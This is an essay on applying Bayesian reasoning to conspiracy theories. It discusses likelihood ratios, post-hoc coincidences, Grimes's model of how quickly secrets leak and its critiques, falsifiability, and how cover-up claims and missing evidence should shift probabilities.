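Allowing for such errors can distort a comparison unless everyone does it. Suppose one fact favours a plot by 100,000 to 1 and another favours an accident by 1,000 to 1, so that together they favour a plot by 100 to 1. If the person arguing for a plot cautiously cuts the first ratio to 30 to 1 and the opponent leaves the second unchanged, the same facts favour an accident by about 33 to 1. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, partly blames Rootclaim's defeat on such a mismatch.

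Very large ratios on both sides also suggest a mistake, as Wilf argued. If there was a plot, the fact that favours an accident by 1,000 to 1 had at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning up. If there was an accident, the fact that favours a plot by 100,000 to 1 had at most a 1-in-100,000 chance. Either something very unlikely happened or somebody misjudged a ratio, and a misjudged ratio is usually more likely.

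### Coincidences found afterwards

John Adams and Thomas Jefferson both died on July 4, 1826, the fiftieth anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a theory that assassins are obsessed with killing Founding Fathers on important dates. The two deaths would be very strong evidence for this theory, but nobody had it until the coincidence suggested it. Treating the deaths as strong evidence anyway is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a gunman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

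Suppose the official's death has 50 features that an investigator could find odd, such as the date, the last phone call and the doorman's absence. Each has a 1-in-50 chance of looking odd by accident, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.98^50, or 36%, so at least one will look odd about 64% of the time. An investigator who picks out the odd feature and gives it a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the odds of a plot from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of 34%. The investigator should instead ask how likely it was that some feature would look odd. Even if a plot made at least one odd feature certain, the ratio would be only 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and the probability of a plot would be under 2%.

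Several oddities together are stronger evidence than one. Three or more of the 50 features will look odd by accident only about 8% of the time, so finding three could have a likelihood ratio of up to 13. An oddity also counts for more if someone named it in advance. If a colleague had said before the search that a murderer would have taken the diary, the missing diary would keep its full ratio of 10, because nobody chose it from a list of 50.

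The events themselves are also selected. If 10,000 officials die in accidents over the years, at least one of the deaths will probably involve a 1-in-10,000 coincidence, and people will talk about that death.

### Multiplying many stages

Sceptics can make almost any plot look impossible by listing everything it required. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticises a forecast of this kind. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50%, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

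The multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Suppose the plot against the official required bribing a guard, switching off the camera and getting the doorman out of the way. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 1,000. But plotters who had bribed the guard would probably have money, nerve and inside help. If they then had a 60% chance of switching off the camera and a 70% chance of getting the doorman out of the way, the result would be 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2%, which is 42 times as high. Yudkowsky thinks that people who know this rule still adjust too little, because imagining that an unlikely stage succeeded changes their minds less than seeing it happen would.

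A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same end, such as a back door for plotters who couldn't bribe the guard. And people tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a longer list almost automatically produces a smaller answer. Ten stages at 50% each give about 1 in 1,000, while ten at 90% give 35%. In the COVID-19 debate, Rootclaim's opponent multiplied twenty stages into odds of about 10²⁵ to 1 against a laboratory leak, a figure that Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later described as trolling.

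Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional and that no alternative route seemed nearly as likely. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the approach before calling it a fallacy.

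Believers can make the reverse mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Someone who lists twenty independent ways plotters could have killed the official, and gives each a modest 5% chance, ends up with a 64% chance that at least one happened. If the true figure for each is 0.1%, the total should be about 2%.

### Too much modesty

According to GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, people who know that any model may be flawed often avoid extreme probabilities altogether. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, such as an asteroid strike or a prank by whoever is simulating the universe. Each is extremely unlikely, but a person who refuses to be more than 99% sure that each of them won't happen must give the sunrise a probability of 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

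Refusing to assign any theory less than 1% is just as damaging with conspiracy theories. Someone who does this and knows of 60 incompatible theories about an assassination has to give them at least 60% in total. That leaves at most 40% for the official account, even if there is no evidence for any of the theories.

*Advancing Certainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that doubt about a model needs reasons just as confidence does. Yudkowsky had said he could not make a million statements as safe as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. The post replies that "science has been wrong before" is a poor reason for doubt once people have found the old mistakes and corrected them. A reader added the example of a $2 lottery ticket with a 1-in-100-million chance of winning $50 million. The ticket is worth 50 cents on average, but a person who refuses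 to assign any probability below one in a million would value it at $50.

The mistake is to treat the last term in the formula for model error, the probability of the evidence if the model is mistaken, as always close to 1. A faulty DNA test may easily produce a match. But even if our astronomy is mistaken, the sun has risen every day in recorded history, so the chance that it won't rise tomorrow is still tiny. A 1% chance that our astronomy is mistaken therefore adds far less than one percentage point to the probability that the sun won't rise.

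A laboratory can estimate its error rate from past cases, but an investigator who hears a single witness describe a secret meeting usually has no such record. If the prior odds of the meeting were 1 to 999, the probability that it took place is about 9% if the witness had a 1-in-100 chance of reporting a meeting that never happened, and about 91% if that chance was 1 in 10,000.

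## Whether a secret could have been kept

People often dismiss a conspiracy theory by saying that somebody would have talked by now. They are treating silence as evidence, so it should have a likelihood ratio, which depends on how well real conspirators keep secrets. In a 2019 survey of research, the psychologist Karen Douglas and colleagues wrote that conspiracies "tend to fail" because plans are hard to carry out and people are hard to keep quiet. They cited four sources, but Hagen found that only one really tries to show this. Of the other three, one concerns accounting fraud, one is Popper's argument against the idea that conspirators control everything, and one, by the philosopher Brian Keeley, mostly assumes that bureaucracies leak. The one that does try is a mathematical model by David Robert Grimes, a physicist who was then working in cancer research at Oxford.

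### Grimes's model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculates the chance that a plot has leaked after a given time:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the probability that at least one leak has exposed the plot, t is the number of years it has lasted, N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

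If each of N people has a probability p of leaking in a given year, and they act independently, all of them stay silent that year with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak that year is therefore r = 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes uses as the average number of leaks per year. If leaks happen independently at this rate, the chance of at least one in t years is L = 1 − exp(−tr). The model assumes that any leak exposes the plot, and it leaves out discovery by outsiders such as journalists, which would make exposure more likely.

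Grimes estimated p from three real conspiracies, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out. Setting L to 0.5 gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

| Case | People (N) | Years (t) | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
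| FBI forensics scandal | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed PRISM in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors observed African-American men with syphilis without treating them, even after penicillin had proved effective, until Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. The FBI scandal concerned unreliable forensic tests that had helped convict innocent people. For his head counts, Grimes used the entire staff of the NSA, the present officer staff of the Public Health Service and the modern staff of the FBI's laboratory. He deliberately chose such large numbers because a higher head count, N, gives a lower p, which makes conspirators look better at keeping secrets.

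Grimes calls the results lower bounds, but that depends on the assumption that PRISM had a 50% chance of being exposed after six years. Plots sometimes come out early through bad luck. If PRISM's chance had been only 10%, p would be about 0.6 in a million, a seventh of Grimes's figure.

### From a few plotters to NASA

Grimes applied the lowest value, 4.09 in a million, to four well-known theories. A moon-landing hoax would have had 411,000 conspirators if everyone who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 knew about it, and the chance of a leak would have passed 95% after 3.68 years. For a suppressed cancer cure known to all 714,000 employees of eight drug companies, the chance would reach 95% in 3.17 years. For a climate-change hoax involving only the 29,000 or so scientists who publish on the subject, it would take almost 27 years to reach 95%.

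Smaller groups are less likely to leak a secret. A secret shared by 1,000 people for 25 years has about a 10% chance of leaking at the low value of p and over a 99% chance at the high value. For ten people over 50 years, the chances are about 0.2% and 12%.

The paper's abstract nevertheless describes conspiracies of 1,000 or more people as quickly becoming "untenable", because Grimes uses a strict standard. His limits on size, such as 2,521 people for a secret lasting five years or 251 for one lasting 50, assume that conspirators will accept no more than a 5% risk of exposure. A plot at the limit therefore has a 95% chance of staying secret for that long. At the low value of p, a secret shared by 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of leaking.

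### The correction and the COVID-19 paper

Grimes also considered plots whose members die off, and here the original equations were wrong. In one example, a group of 5,000 conspirators halves every ten years. The published curve rose to a 12% chance of exposure after 14 years and then fell, but the chance that a plot has been exposed by a given date can't go down as the date gets later. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, compared the falling curves to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had multiplied the total time by the current leak rate, as if the group had always been as small as it was at the end.

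Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published that March, adds up the changing rate over time instead:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds)

N(s) is the number of conspirators still alive after s years. In the example, the chance of exposure is then about 20% after 14 years and levels off at about 30%. For a single event whose conspirators are 40 years old on average, at most about 1,328 people can be involved if the risk of exposure within ten years is to stay below 5%. The results for groups of constant size, including all the headline figures, did not change.

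Those figures contain another error, which the correction did not address. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' site, points out that Grimes used the chance of at least one leak in a year instead of the average number of leaks per year, N × p. The two are almost equal for small groups, but for the supposed moon hoax N × p is 1.68, while Grimes's expression gives 0.81. Because his expression can never exceed 1, no plot of any size could reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years. With the correct rate, the moon hoax would reach it in about 1.8 years, so the error made the secret look easier to keep.

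*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected model week by week, which makes this slip much smaller, and let the number of conspirators grow as more researchers published on the virus. If public health bodies alone were hiding a hoax, the chance of exposure would take 171 weeks to reach 50% and 740 weeks, or about 14 years, to reach 95%. Adding the researchers cuts these times to 50 and 97 weeks. If telephone companies, with about 2.1 million employees, were covering up a link between 5G radiation and the disease, the chance of exposure would reach 95% in 20 weeks.

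The predicted exposure is quick because the head counts are large. Grimes argues that scientific fraud can't be confined to a few insiders because other scientists check the work. Laboratories around the world could examine the virus's genome from January 2020, so people outside the plot would have been able to see any signs of engineering. This is a good argument against the claim that the pandemic was a hoax, but a weaker one against a secret that leaves nothing for outsiders to check. If only 12 people knew such a secret, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 1.5% even at the high value of p.

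### Who knew?

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the head counts guesswork. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM includes everyone at the NSA, even janitors, when hundreds or even tens of people may have known. Hagen similarly objects to the figure of 411,000 for the moon landings, since a few hundred people might have been enough for a hoax.

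The number of people who knew the secret has to be estimated in the same way for the known conspiracy and the suspected one. Suppose 300 people knew of a moon hoax that has lasted 57 years. At Grimes's low value of p, the chance of a leak by now is only about 7%. But Grimes got that value by assuming that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, p is a hundred times higher and the chance of a leak by now is 99.9%. Counting all the staff in the known case but only the insiders in the suspected one makes secrets look far easier to keep than they are.

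Staff numbers are also a poor guide to how many people could find out. Dentith's *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* objects that none of the three cases fits a model in which conspirators leak. Snowden and Buxtun discovered what others were doing, and Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, found the problems by checking his colleagues' work. Hagen answers that all three were at least insiders, so counting employees is not absurd. But the number of employees in a position to notice varies widely. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, while the NSA restricted access to its programmes.

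The number of conspirators a theory requires depends on what other evidence it has to explain. Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted paper suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, later alleged that scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control had hidden such a link. In a radio debate that Hagen describes, Grimes said this would take at least 25,000 collaborators, and Wakefield said it took five. Five people could falsify one study, but they could not make researchers in other countries, working with their own data, find no link either. A few hundred people at NASA could not have controlled the Soviet astronomers who tracked the Moon flight and had strong reason to expose a fake.

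### Secrets that never came out

Grimes estimated p only from plots that were exposed, as Tsapos objected. Plots that stay hidden may have better discipline or harsher punishments for talking, so p could be lower for them. Grimes concedes the possible bias but thinks the generous head counts more than offset it. In the comments on the paper, Robbins objected that three examples could not yield a general value of p. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, replied that nobody had estimated p at all before. The economist Richard Tol still thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion.

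Price-fixing cartels show how large this bias can be. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, a paper from the Spanish competition authority (CNMC), reports Bryant and Eckard's estimate that US authorities had a 13% to 17% chance of detecting a price-fixing agreement in a given year. At 15% a year, authorities would detect about 80% of agreements that lasted ten years. But the estimate is based on how long the known cartels had lasted. In *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013), Peter Ormosi tried to count the unknown ones too, using a method ecologists use to count wildlife. If someone marks and releases 50 fish in a lake, and 10 of the next 50 caught have marks, the lake holds about 250. Ormosi applied the same reasoning to 588 firms that the European Commission had caught, and concluded that fewer than a fifth of cartel firms are discovered.

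The two estimates cover different places and periods, and cartels face regulators whom Grimes's model ignores. Still, the estimates show that known conspiracies can have a high rate of exposure even if most conspirators get away with it. Exposure may also come too late to matter. Hagen gives the example of the propaganda for the Iraq war, which had already worked by the time people recognised it as a conspiracy, if they did so at all.

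The length of the secrets is also open to dispute. Grimes counts the Tuskegee secret from 1947, because the study became unethical once penicillin was available. Hagen objects that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. That lowers p to 2.6 in a million, which is below the PRISM figure and is therefore the estimate most favorable to secrecy. The moon hoax then takes 4.6 years instead of 3.7 to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

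Hagen also calls the 40 years a simple proof that Grimes is wrong. Since such a secret lasted that long, Hagen argues, nobody can safely dismiss a theory that requires several thousand people to keep a secret for a few decades. The example refutes the claim about 1,000 people in Grimes's abstract but not the formula, because even at Grimes's original value of p, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

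### Leaks that nobody believes

Hagen's most important objection is that a leak may not expose anything. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden did. Little happened until Snowden produced documents. A group that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but nothing came of it.

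These failures don't make Grimes's p too high for the three cases, because Grimes measured the time until a leak succeeded, but they make it risky to use the same p elsewhere. Snowden had documents and the Tuskegee doctors had published reports of their study, but a plot that left nothing in writing could stay secret even after several people confessed.

Some disputed events have produced confessions. Lloyd Jowers said he had played a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed, but the government rejected the claim. Hagen doesn't argue that such confessions are true, only that they seldom settle the matter. For King's death, therefore, the evidence to weigh is a confession that the authorities did not believe, rather than an absence of confessions. Famous killings attract false confessions. If a confession would turn up 90% of the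 time after a plot and 60% of the time without one, its likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

### The likelihood ratio of silence

The probability of no genuine leak is 1 if there was no plot, because there was no secret to leak, and 1 − L if there was a plot. The likelihood ratio for a plot, given that nothing has leaked, is therefore 1 − L. The table shows this ratio for the low and high values of p.

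| People | Years of silence | Ratio at low p | Ratio at high p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.37 | below 1 in a billion |

If three people had plotted against the official who fell down the stairs, the likelihood ratio for a year of silence would be at least 0.999, so the odds of a plot would stay at almost exactly 1 to 99. Ross (2022) makes the same point about better-known theories in *Can You Keep a Secret?* One version of the Kennedy theory needs only a few senior CIA officials and Allen Dulles, the agency's former director, who sat on the commission that investigated the killing. By Grimes's method, 100 conspirators would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of a leak. Silence is also weak evidence against theories about recent events, unless they involve enormous numbers of people.

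When p is uncertain, the right procedure is to average the probability of silence over the possible values of p rather than pick one value. Suppose the low and high values are equally likely for a plot of 1,000 people. The ratio after 25 years is the average of 0.90 and 0.004, or about 0.45. Another 25 years of silence multiplies it only by about 0.9, because a group that has already kept quiet for 25 years almost certainly has the low value of p. This partly answers Ross's complaint that the model treats each year as independent, when people who have kept a secret for years are likely to go on keeping it.

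For very large plots, the formula gives ratios too small to believe. For a moon hoax with 411,000 conspirators, the ratio after 57 years is less than 1 in 10¹⁹, but the model is much less certain than that. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 50% chance that the secret would have held in that case, the ratio can't fall below 0.005. That is still strong evidence against a hoax, since it would turn prior odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1 to 200,000.

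Ross reads Grimes as showing that the climate-hoax theory has about a 5% probability of being true, given the number of conspirators it needs. But the 5% is the probability of silence if there were a hoax, not the probability of a hoax given the silence. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy in reverse. With prior odds of 1 to 99, a likelihood ratio of 0.05 lowers the probability of a hoax to about 0.05%. Ross is right, however, that silence is only part of the evidence. Other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would exactly cancel the 0.05, so someone who thinks they have such evidence has no reason to give up the theory merely because nobody has talked.

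Believers sometimes explain the silence by adding investigators and journalists to the plot. Keeley thinks conspiracy theories tend to grow this way as successive inquiries fail to confirm them. At the low value of p, a plot of 100 people that has stayed secret for 60 years has a ratio of 0.98. If the plot has to include 10,000 people to account for the failed inquiries, the ratio falls to 0.09. Ross replies that conspirators can mislead investigators without recruiting them, which keeps the group small but requires the deception to have worked every time.

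## Theories that can absorb any evidence

When an inquiry finds no evidence of a plot, a believer may say that the plotters deceived the investigators. The believer has then added an assumption, which philosophers call an auxiliary hypothesis, to the theory. With enough of these, a theory can fit any evidence, and critics often conclude that it is worthless because nothing could show that it is false.

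### Popper's test

The criticism that a theory can absorb any evidence goes back to Karl Popper, who proposed in 1934 that scientific hypotheses must be falsifiable. *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions* (Alamino, 2019) defines a hypothesis as falsifiable if some experiment, possible at least in principle, could rule it out with certainty. If no experiment could do this, every result is consistent with the hypothesis, so it predicts nothing. The theory that a secret group controls all the evidence about itself is not falsifiable in this sense.

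Many good theories can't be refuted on their own either, because nobody can test a theory without assuming other things. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those other assumptions is wrong. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates this with Uranus, which did not follow the path that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated in 1845 where an unseen one would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune a year later.

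Le Verrier later used the same reasoning for Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly wrong, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier believed in it until he died, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explains Mercury's orbit without it. A ban on auxiliary hypotheses would have prevented this mistake, but it would also have prevented the discovery of Neptune.

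Keeley (1999) argues in *Of Conspiracy Theories* that falsifiability is a reasonable demand only when no powerful people are steering the investigation away from the truth. He asks readers to imagine that neutrinos, which are already hard to detect, were actively trying to avoid detection. People who investigate a conspiracy face this problem. Richard Nixon obstructed the early inquiries into Watergate. Oliver North, a White House aide, did the same in the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials evaded a congressional ban on funding Nicaraguan rebels. Anyone who had applied Popper's test strictly might have dropped both theories too early, though both were true.

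### Errant data

Keeley thinks that conspiracy theories attract people because they explain more than the official account does. They draw mainly on errant data, Keeley's term for facts that the official account leaves unexplained or seems to contradict. Keeley's example is Timothy McVeigh's 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Early news reports suggested that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF), which had an office in the building, had received a warning, and the official account did not explain those reports. McVeigh also drove away in a car without licence plates, which seems too careless for someone capable of planning the attack. One theory holds that the BATF was watching the bombers, failed to stop them and then made McVeigh the scapegoat. This would explain the reports and McVeigh's carelessness as well as the explosion.

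Keeley replies that a good theory shouldn't explain all the data because some of the data are false. Witnesses misremember, and reporters make mistakes in the first hours of a crisis. Suppose investigators collect 200 independent reports about an event, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average four will be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are right is under 2%. An account that explains every report therefore almost certainly explains at least one false report.

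The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies from critics of this argument, who point out that conspiracy theories also have errant data, or facts they don't explain. The official account of the Kennedy assassination does not explain why some witnesses heard more than three shots, but some conspiracy theories about September 11 also can't explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility. The philosopher Steve Clarke adds that the facts a person sees as errant depend on the theory that person already accepts.

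A likelihood ratio compares how probable a fact is under each theory. If an innocent driver has no licence plate one time in 1,000 and a fleeing bomber one time in 2,000, the missing plate favours McVeigh's innocence by only 2 to 1. The missing plate is surprising under the official account, but nearly as surprising if he was innocent.

### Distrust that has to spread

Keeley's main objection to some conspiracy theories is that their defenders have to distrust more and more people. The Oklahoma City theory at first required only a few BATF agents and their superiors to lie. The FBI then investigated and reported no BATF plot, so defenders had to conclude that the FBI had joined it. They had to conclude the same about journalists who should have uncovered the plot.

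Holocaust denial is an extreme case. As Gershman describes it, deniers have to explain why the Jewish population of Europe fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why the immigration statistics don't show it, and if they say the statistics are false, they have to explain why someone falsified them. Keeley quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson's remark that a conspiracy able to deceive us about six million deaths could deceive us about anything. A denier would then have no good reason to believe that the Second World War took place.

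Clarke replies that believers can usually limit their distrust to particular people. Someone who suspected Nixon's aides did not have to distrust the US government as an institution. The philosopher Juha Räikkä also thinks that most conspiracy theories don't require widespread distrust, but agrees that those that do are less credible. Lee Basham, another philosopher, thinks the argument is circular, because we can't know how far to trust institutions without already knowing how much conspiracy there is, and much of our information about that comes from the institutions.

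Keeley's objection therefore applies mainly to large theories, and it doesn't tell us how much distrust is too much. Keeley says people should stop when a theory requires "more skepticism than we can stomach". Assigning a probability to each added assumption gives a more definite answer.

### An inquiry that finds nothing

Suppose that a conspiracy has a prior probability of 10% and that, if it exists, there is a 20% chance that a successful cover-up protects it. An official inquiry then finds nothing. If there is no conspiracy, an inquiry still turns up something suspicious 5% of the time, so the chance of finding nothing is 95%. The chance is the same if there is a conspiracy with a successful cover-up, because the cover-up makes everything look as if there were no conspiracy. If there is a conspiracy without a successful cover-up, the chance of finding nothing is only 10%.

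| Possibility | Before the inquiry | Chance of finding nothing | After the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conspiracy | 90% | 0.95 | 96.9% |
| Conspiracy with a successful cover-up | 2% | 0.95 | 2.2% |
| Conspiracy without one | 8% | 0.1 | 0.9% |

The probability of a conspiracy falls from 10% to about 3%, while the probability of a cover-up, given a conspiracy, rises from 20% to about 70%. The believer is right that any conspiracy probably included a cover-up, but this is because the inquiry has nearly ruled out conspiracies without one. The probability of a conspiracy with a cover-up stays at about 2%.

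The believer may answer that the theory always included a cover-up. The whole 10% then belongs to a conspiracy that would leave an inquiry with nothing to find, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and the probability stays at 10%. But this answer is honest only if the believer gave 10% to a conspiracy with a successful cover-up before the inquiry began. Someone who gave that version 2% and claims 10% afterwards has multiplied its probability by five without any evidence.

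The result depends on the 0.1 chance that such an inquiry misses a conspiracy that nobody has managed to hide. Keeley argues in a 2003 paper, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a failed search should lower a theory's credibility if the search was diligent and similar searches have succeeded in similar cases. An inquiry with no power to call witnesses might miss an unhidden conspiracy 80% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the probability only from 10% to about 9%.

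If more inquiries follow and the original cover-up defeats all of them, the probability of a conspiracy falls to 2.3% after the second failure and then levels off at about 2.2%. If each inquiry instead needs its own cover-up, because different people run it, and each cover-up has a 20% chance of success whatever happened before, the probability falls to 0.9% after two failures and 0.25% after three. These figures illustrate Keeley's point about the FBI and the press. A theory that explains three failures by one deception loses much less probability than a theory that needs three separate deceptions.

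### Missing evidence as proof

Some believers treat the lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up. Keeley partly agrees, writing that missing and contrary evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" conspiracy theories. Under Bayes' rule, a lack of evidence can support a theory only if finding evidence would have counted against it, a condition believers seldom accept.

Before an inquiry reports, a person can work out the probability they would give the theory after each possible result. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the probability they give it now:

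P(C) = P(N) × P(C|N) + P(F) × P(C|F)

Here C is the conspiracy, N is the inquiry finding nothing, and F is the inquiry finding something. Yudkowsky named this rule conservation of expected evidence. In the example, the inquiry has an 88.2% chance of finding nothing, which would lower the probability of a conspiracy to 3.1%, and an 11.8% chance of finding something, which would raise it to 61.9%. The weighted average is 10%, the prior.

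If finding nothing raises the probability of a conspiracy, then finding something has to lower it. Suppose a believer who gives the same 0.882 probability to an empty report says that such a report would raise the probability of a conspiracy from 10% to 11%. The believer must then accept that incriminating documents would lower it to about 2.5%. An empty report could not raise it above 11.3%, even if the documents would reduce it to zero.

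A cover-up becomes slightly more probable when an inquiry finds nothing. In the example, the probability of a conspiracy with a successful cover-up rises from 2% to 2.2% if the inquiry finds nothing, and falls to 0.8% if it finds something. The rise is small because we would also expect the inquiry to find nothing if there were no conspiracy.

Missing evidence can strongly support a conspiracy theory if the evidence would probably exist had there been no conspiracy. Suppose a ministry nearly always keeps minutes of its meetings, but the minutes for the week of an official's death are gone. If minutes go missing 30% of the time when there was a plot and 2% of the time when there wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 15, and a 10% prior probability of a plot rises to about 63%. But anyone who reasons this way must also accept that finding ordinary minutes would have lowered the probability to about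 7%. So it is useful to ask believers, before the search, which result would make them less confident.

### What it costs to fit everything

A theory that is consistent with every possible result can still lose to a rival. Suppose the post-mortem on an official who fell down the stairs could have ten different results. If the fall was an accident, the probability of a head injury is 90%. If there was a plot, each result has a probability of 10%, because the plotters could have killed the official in any of ten ways. A head injury is therefore consistent with a plot, but finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of an accident. If the two explanations started at even odds, the probability of a plot falls to 10%.

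Two more independent results of this kind would make the odds 729 to 1 against the plot, even though the plot theory could accommodate every result. Its flexibility can also help it. If the accident theory spreads its remaining 10% evenly over the other nine results, each gets about 1.1%, and any of them would favour the plot by 9 to 1.

A believer could add afterwards that the plotters chose a head injury to make the death look like an accident. This version fits the result perfectly, but it was one of ten equally likely versions, so it started with only a tenth of the theory's probability. The ratio against the plot is still 9 to 1. If there had been reason beforehand to expect the plotters to imitate an accident 60% of the time, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1.

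Gershman calls this penalty the Bayesian Occam's razor, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. On his account, an "ad hoc" assumption is just one that had a low prior probability and makes the observed facts very likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses* considers a hypothesis that fits the evidence badly when combined with the best-supported assumptions and much better when combined with others. Switching assumptions improves the fit, but the new combination can't be more probable than the less well-supported assumptions it contains.

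### When protecting a belief is rational

The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out in 2001 how a failed prediction should affect a theory and an auxiliary hypothesis. Let h be the theory and a the auxiliary hypothesis. Suppose the evidence e rules out the combination of the two but fits every other combination equally well. All we learn from e is that h and a are not both true, and Bayes' rule then gives

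P(h|e) = P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)] / [1 − P(a|h) × P(h)].

The top of the fraction is the probability that a is false if h is true, and the bottom is the probability that at least one of a and h is false. The fraction is below 1 whenever there was any doubt about h and any chance of a, so the evidence lowers the probability of h. How far it falls depends on the starting probabilities.

*Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) applies the formula to conspiracy theories. One example is the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph shows Gates being vaccinated, which would be strange if the theory were true and the photograph genuine. The table shows how three people should respond if they initially treat whether the theory is true and whether the photograph is genuine as independent questions.

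| Theory before | Photograph genuine, before | Theory after | Photograph genuine, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 89% |

The first person decides that the photograph is almost certainly a fake and still believes the theory. The third trusts the photograph and almost entirely rejects the theory. Both have followed Bayes' rule. Poth and Dolega conclude that explaining away contrary evidence is not irrational in itself.

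Poth and Dolega borrow Strevens's distinction between "glorious" and "desperate" rescues of a theory. Proposing Neptune to protect Newton's theory was glorious, because Newton's theory had a much better record than the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Poth and Dolega count Watergate as glorious too. When Nixon's staff denied everything, people who suspected a conspiracy assumed a cover-up, and the White House tapes later confirmed it. Rescuing the Gates theory is desperate, because the theory has little evidence behind it, while the health workers it accuses of faking the injection have a good record. Clarke similarly contrasts the Watergate theory, which led journalists to successful predictions, with the theory that Elvis Presley faked his funeral, which produced no new predictions that anyone confirmed. The philosopher Charles Pigden objects that Clarke has not shown that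 conspiracy theories in general are like the Elvis theory, since historians accept many of them.

### Objections to the rational defence

The philosopher Giulia Napolitano argues that people who believe conspiracy theories insulate them completely from evidence, by treating any new fact as equally likely whether or not the theory is true. This is justified only if the theory is too vague to predict anything, and Napolitano doubts that people hold such vague theories without also believing specific claims that evidence could refute. Poth and Dolega reply that believers may only seem to insulate their theories, when they are really giving up auxiliary hypotheses to protect the main belief. The disagreement is partly about how believers actually respond to evidence, since Strevens's formula doesn't describe someone whose confidence stays the same after ten failed predictions.

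The assumption that e fits every other combination equally well also helps the believer. If Gates had planned the pandemic, he might have staged a vaccination for the cameras, but he might also have avoided the subject. Suppose there was only a one in five chance that he would have staged one. The first person in the table should then lower the probability of the theory from 90% to about 47%, rather than to 82%. A believer often has an explanation that would make the evidence certain, but that explanation may be improbable even if the theory is true.

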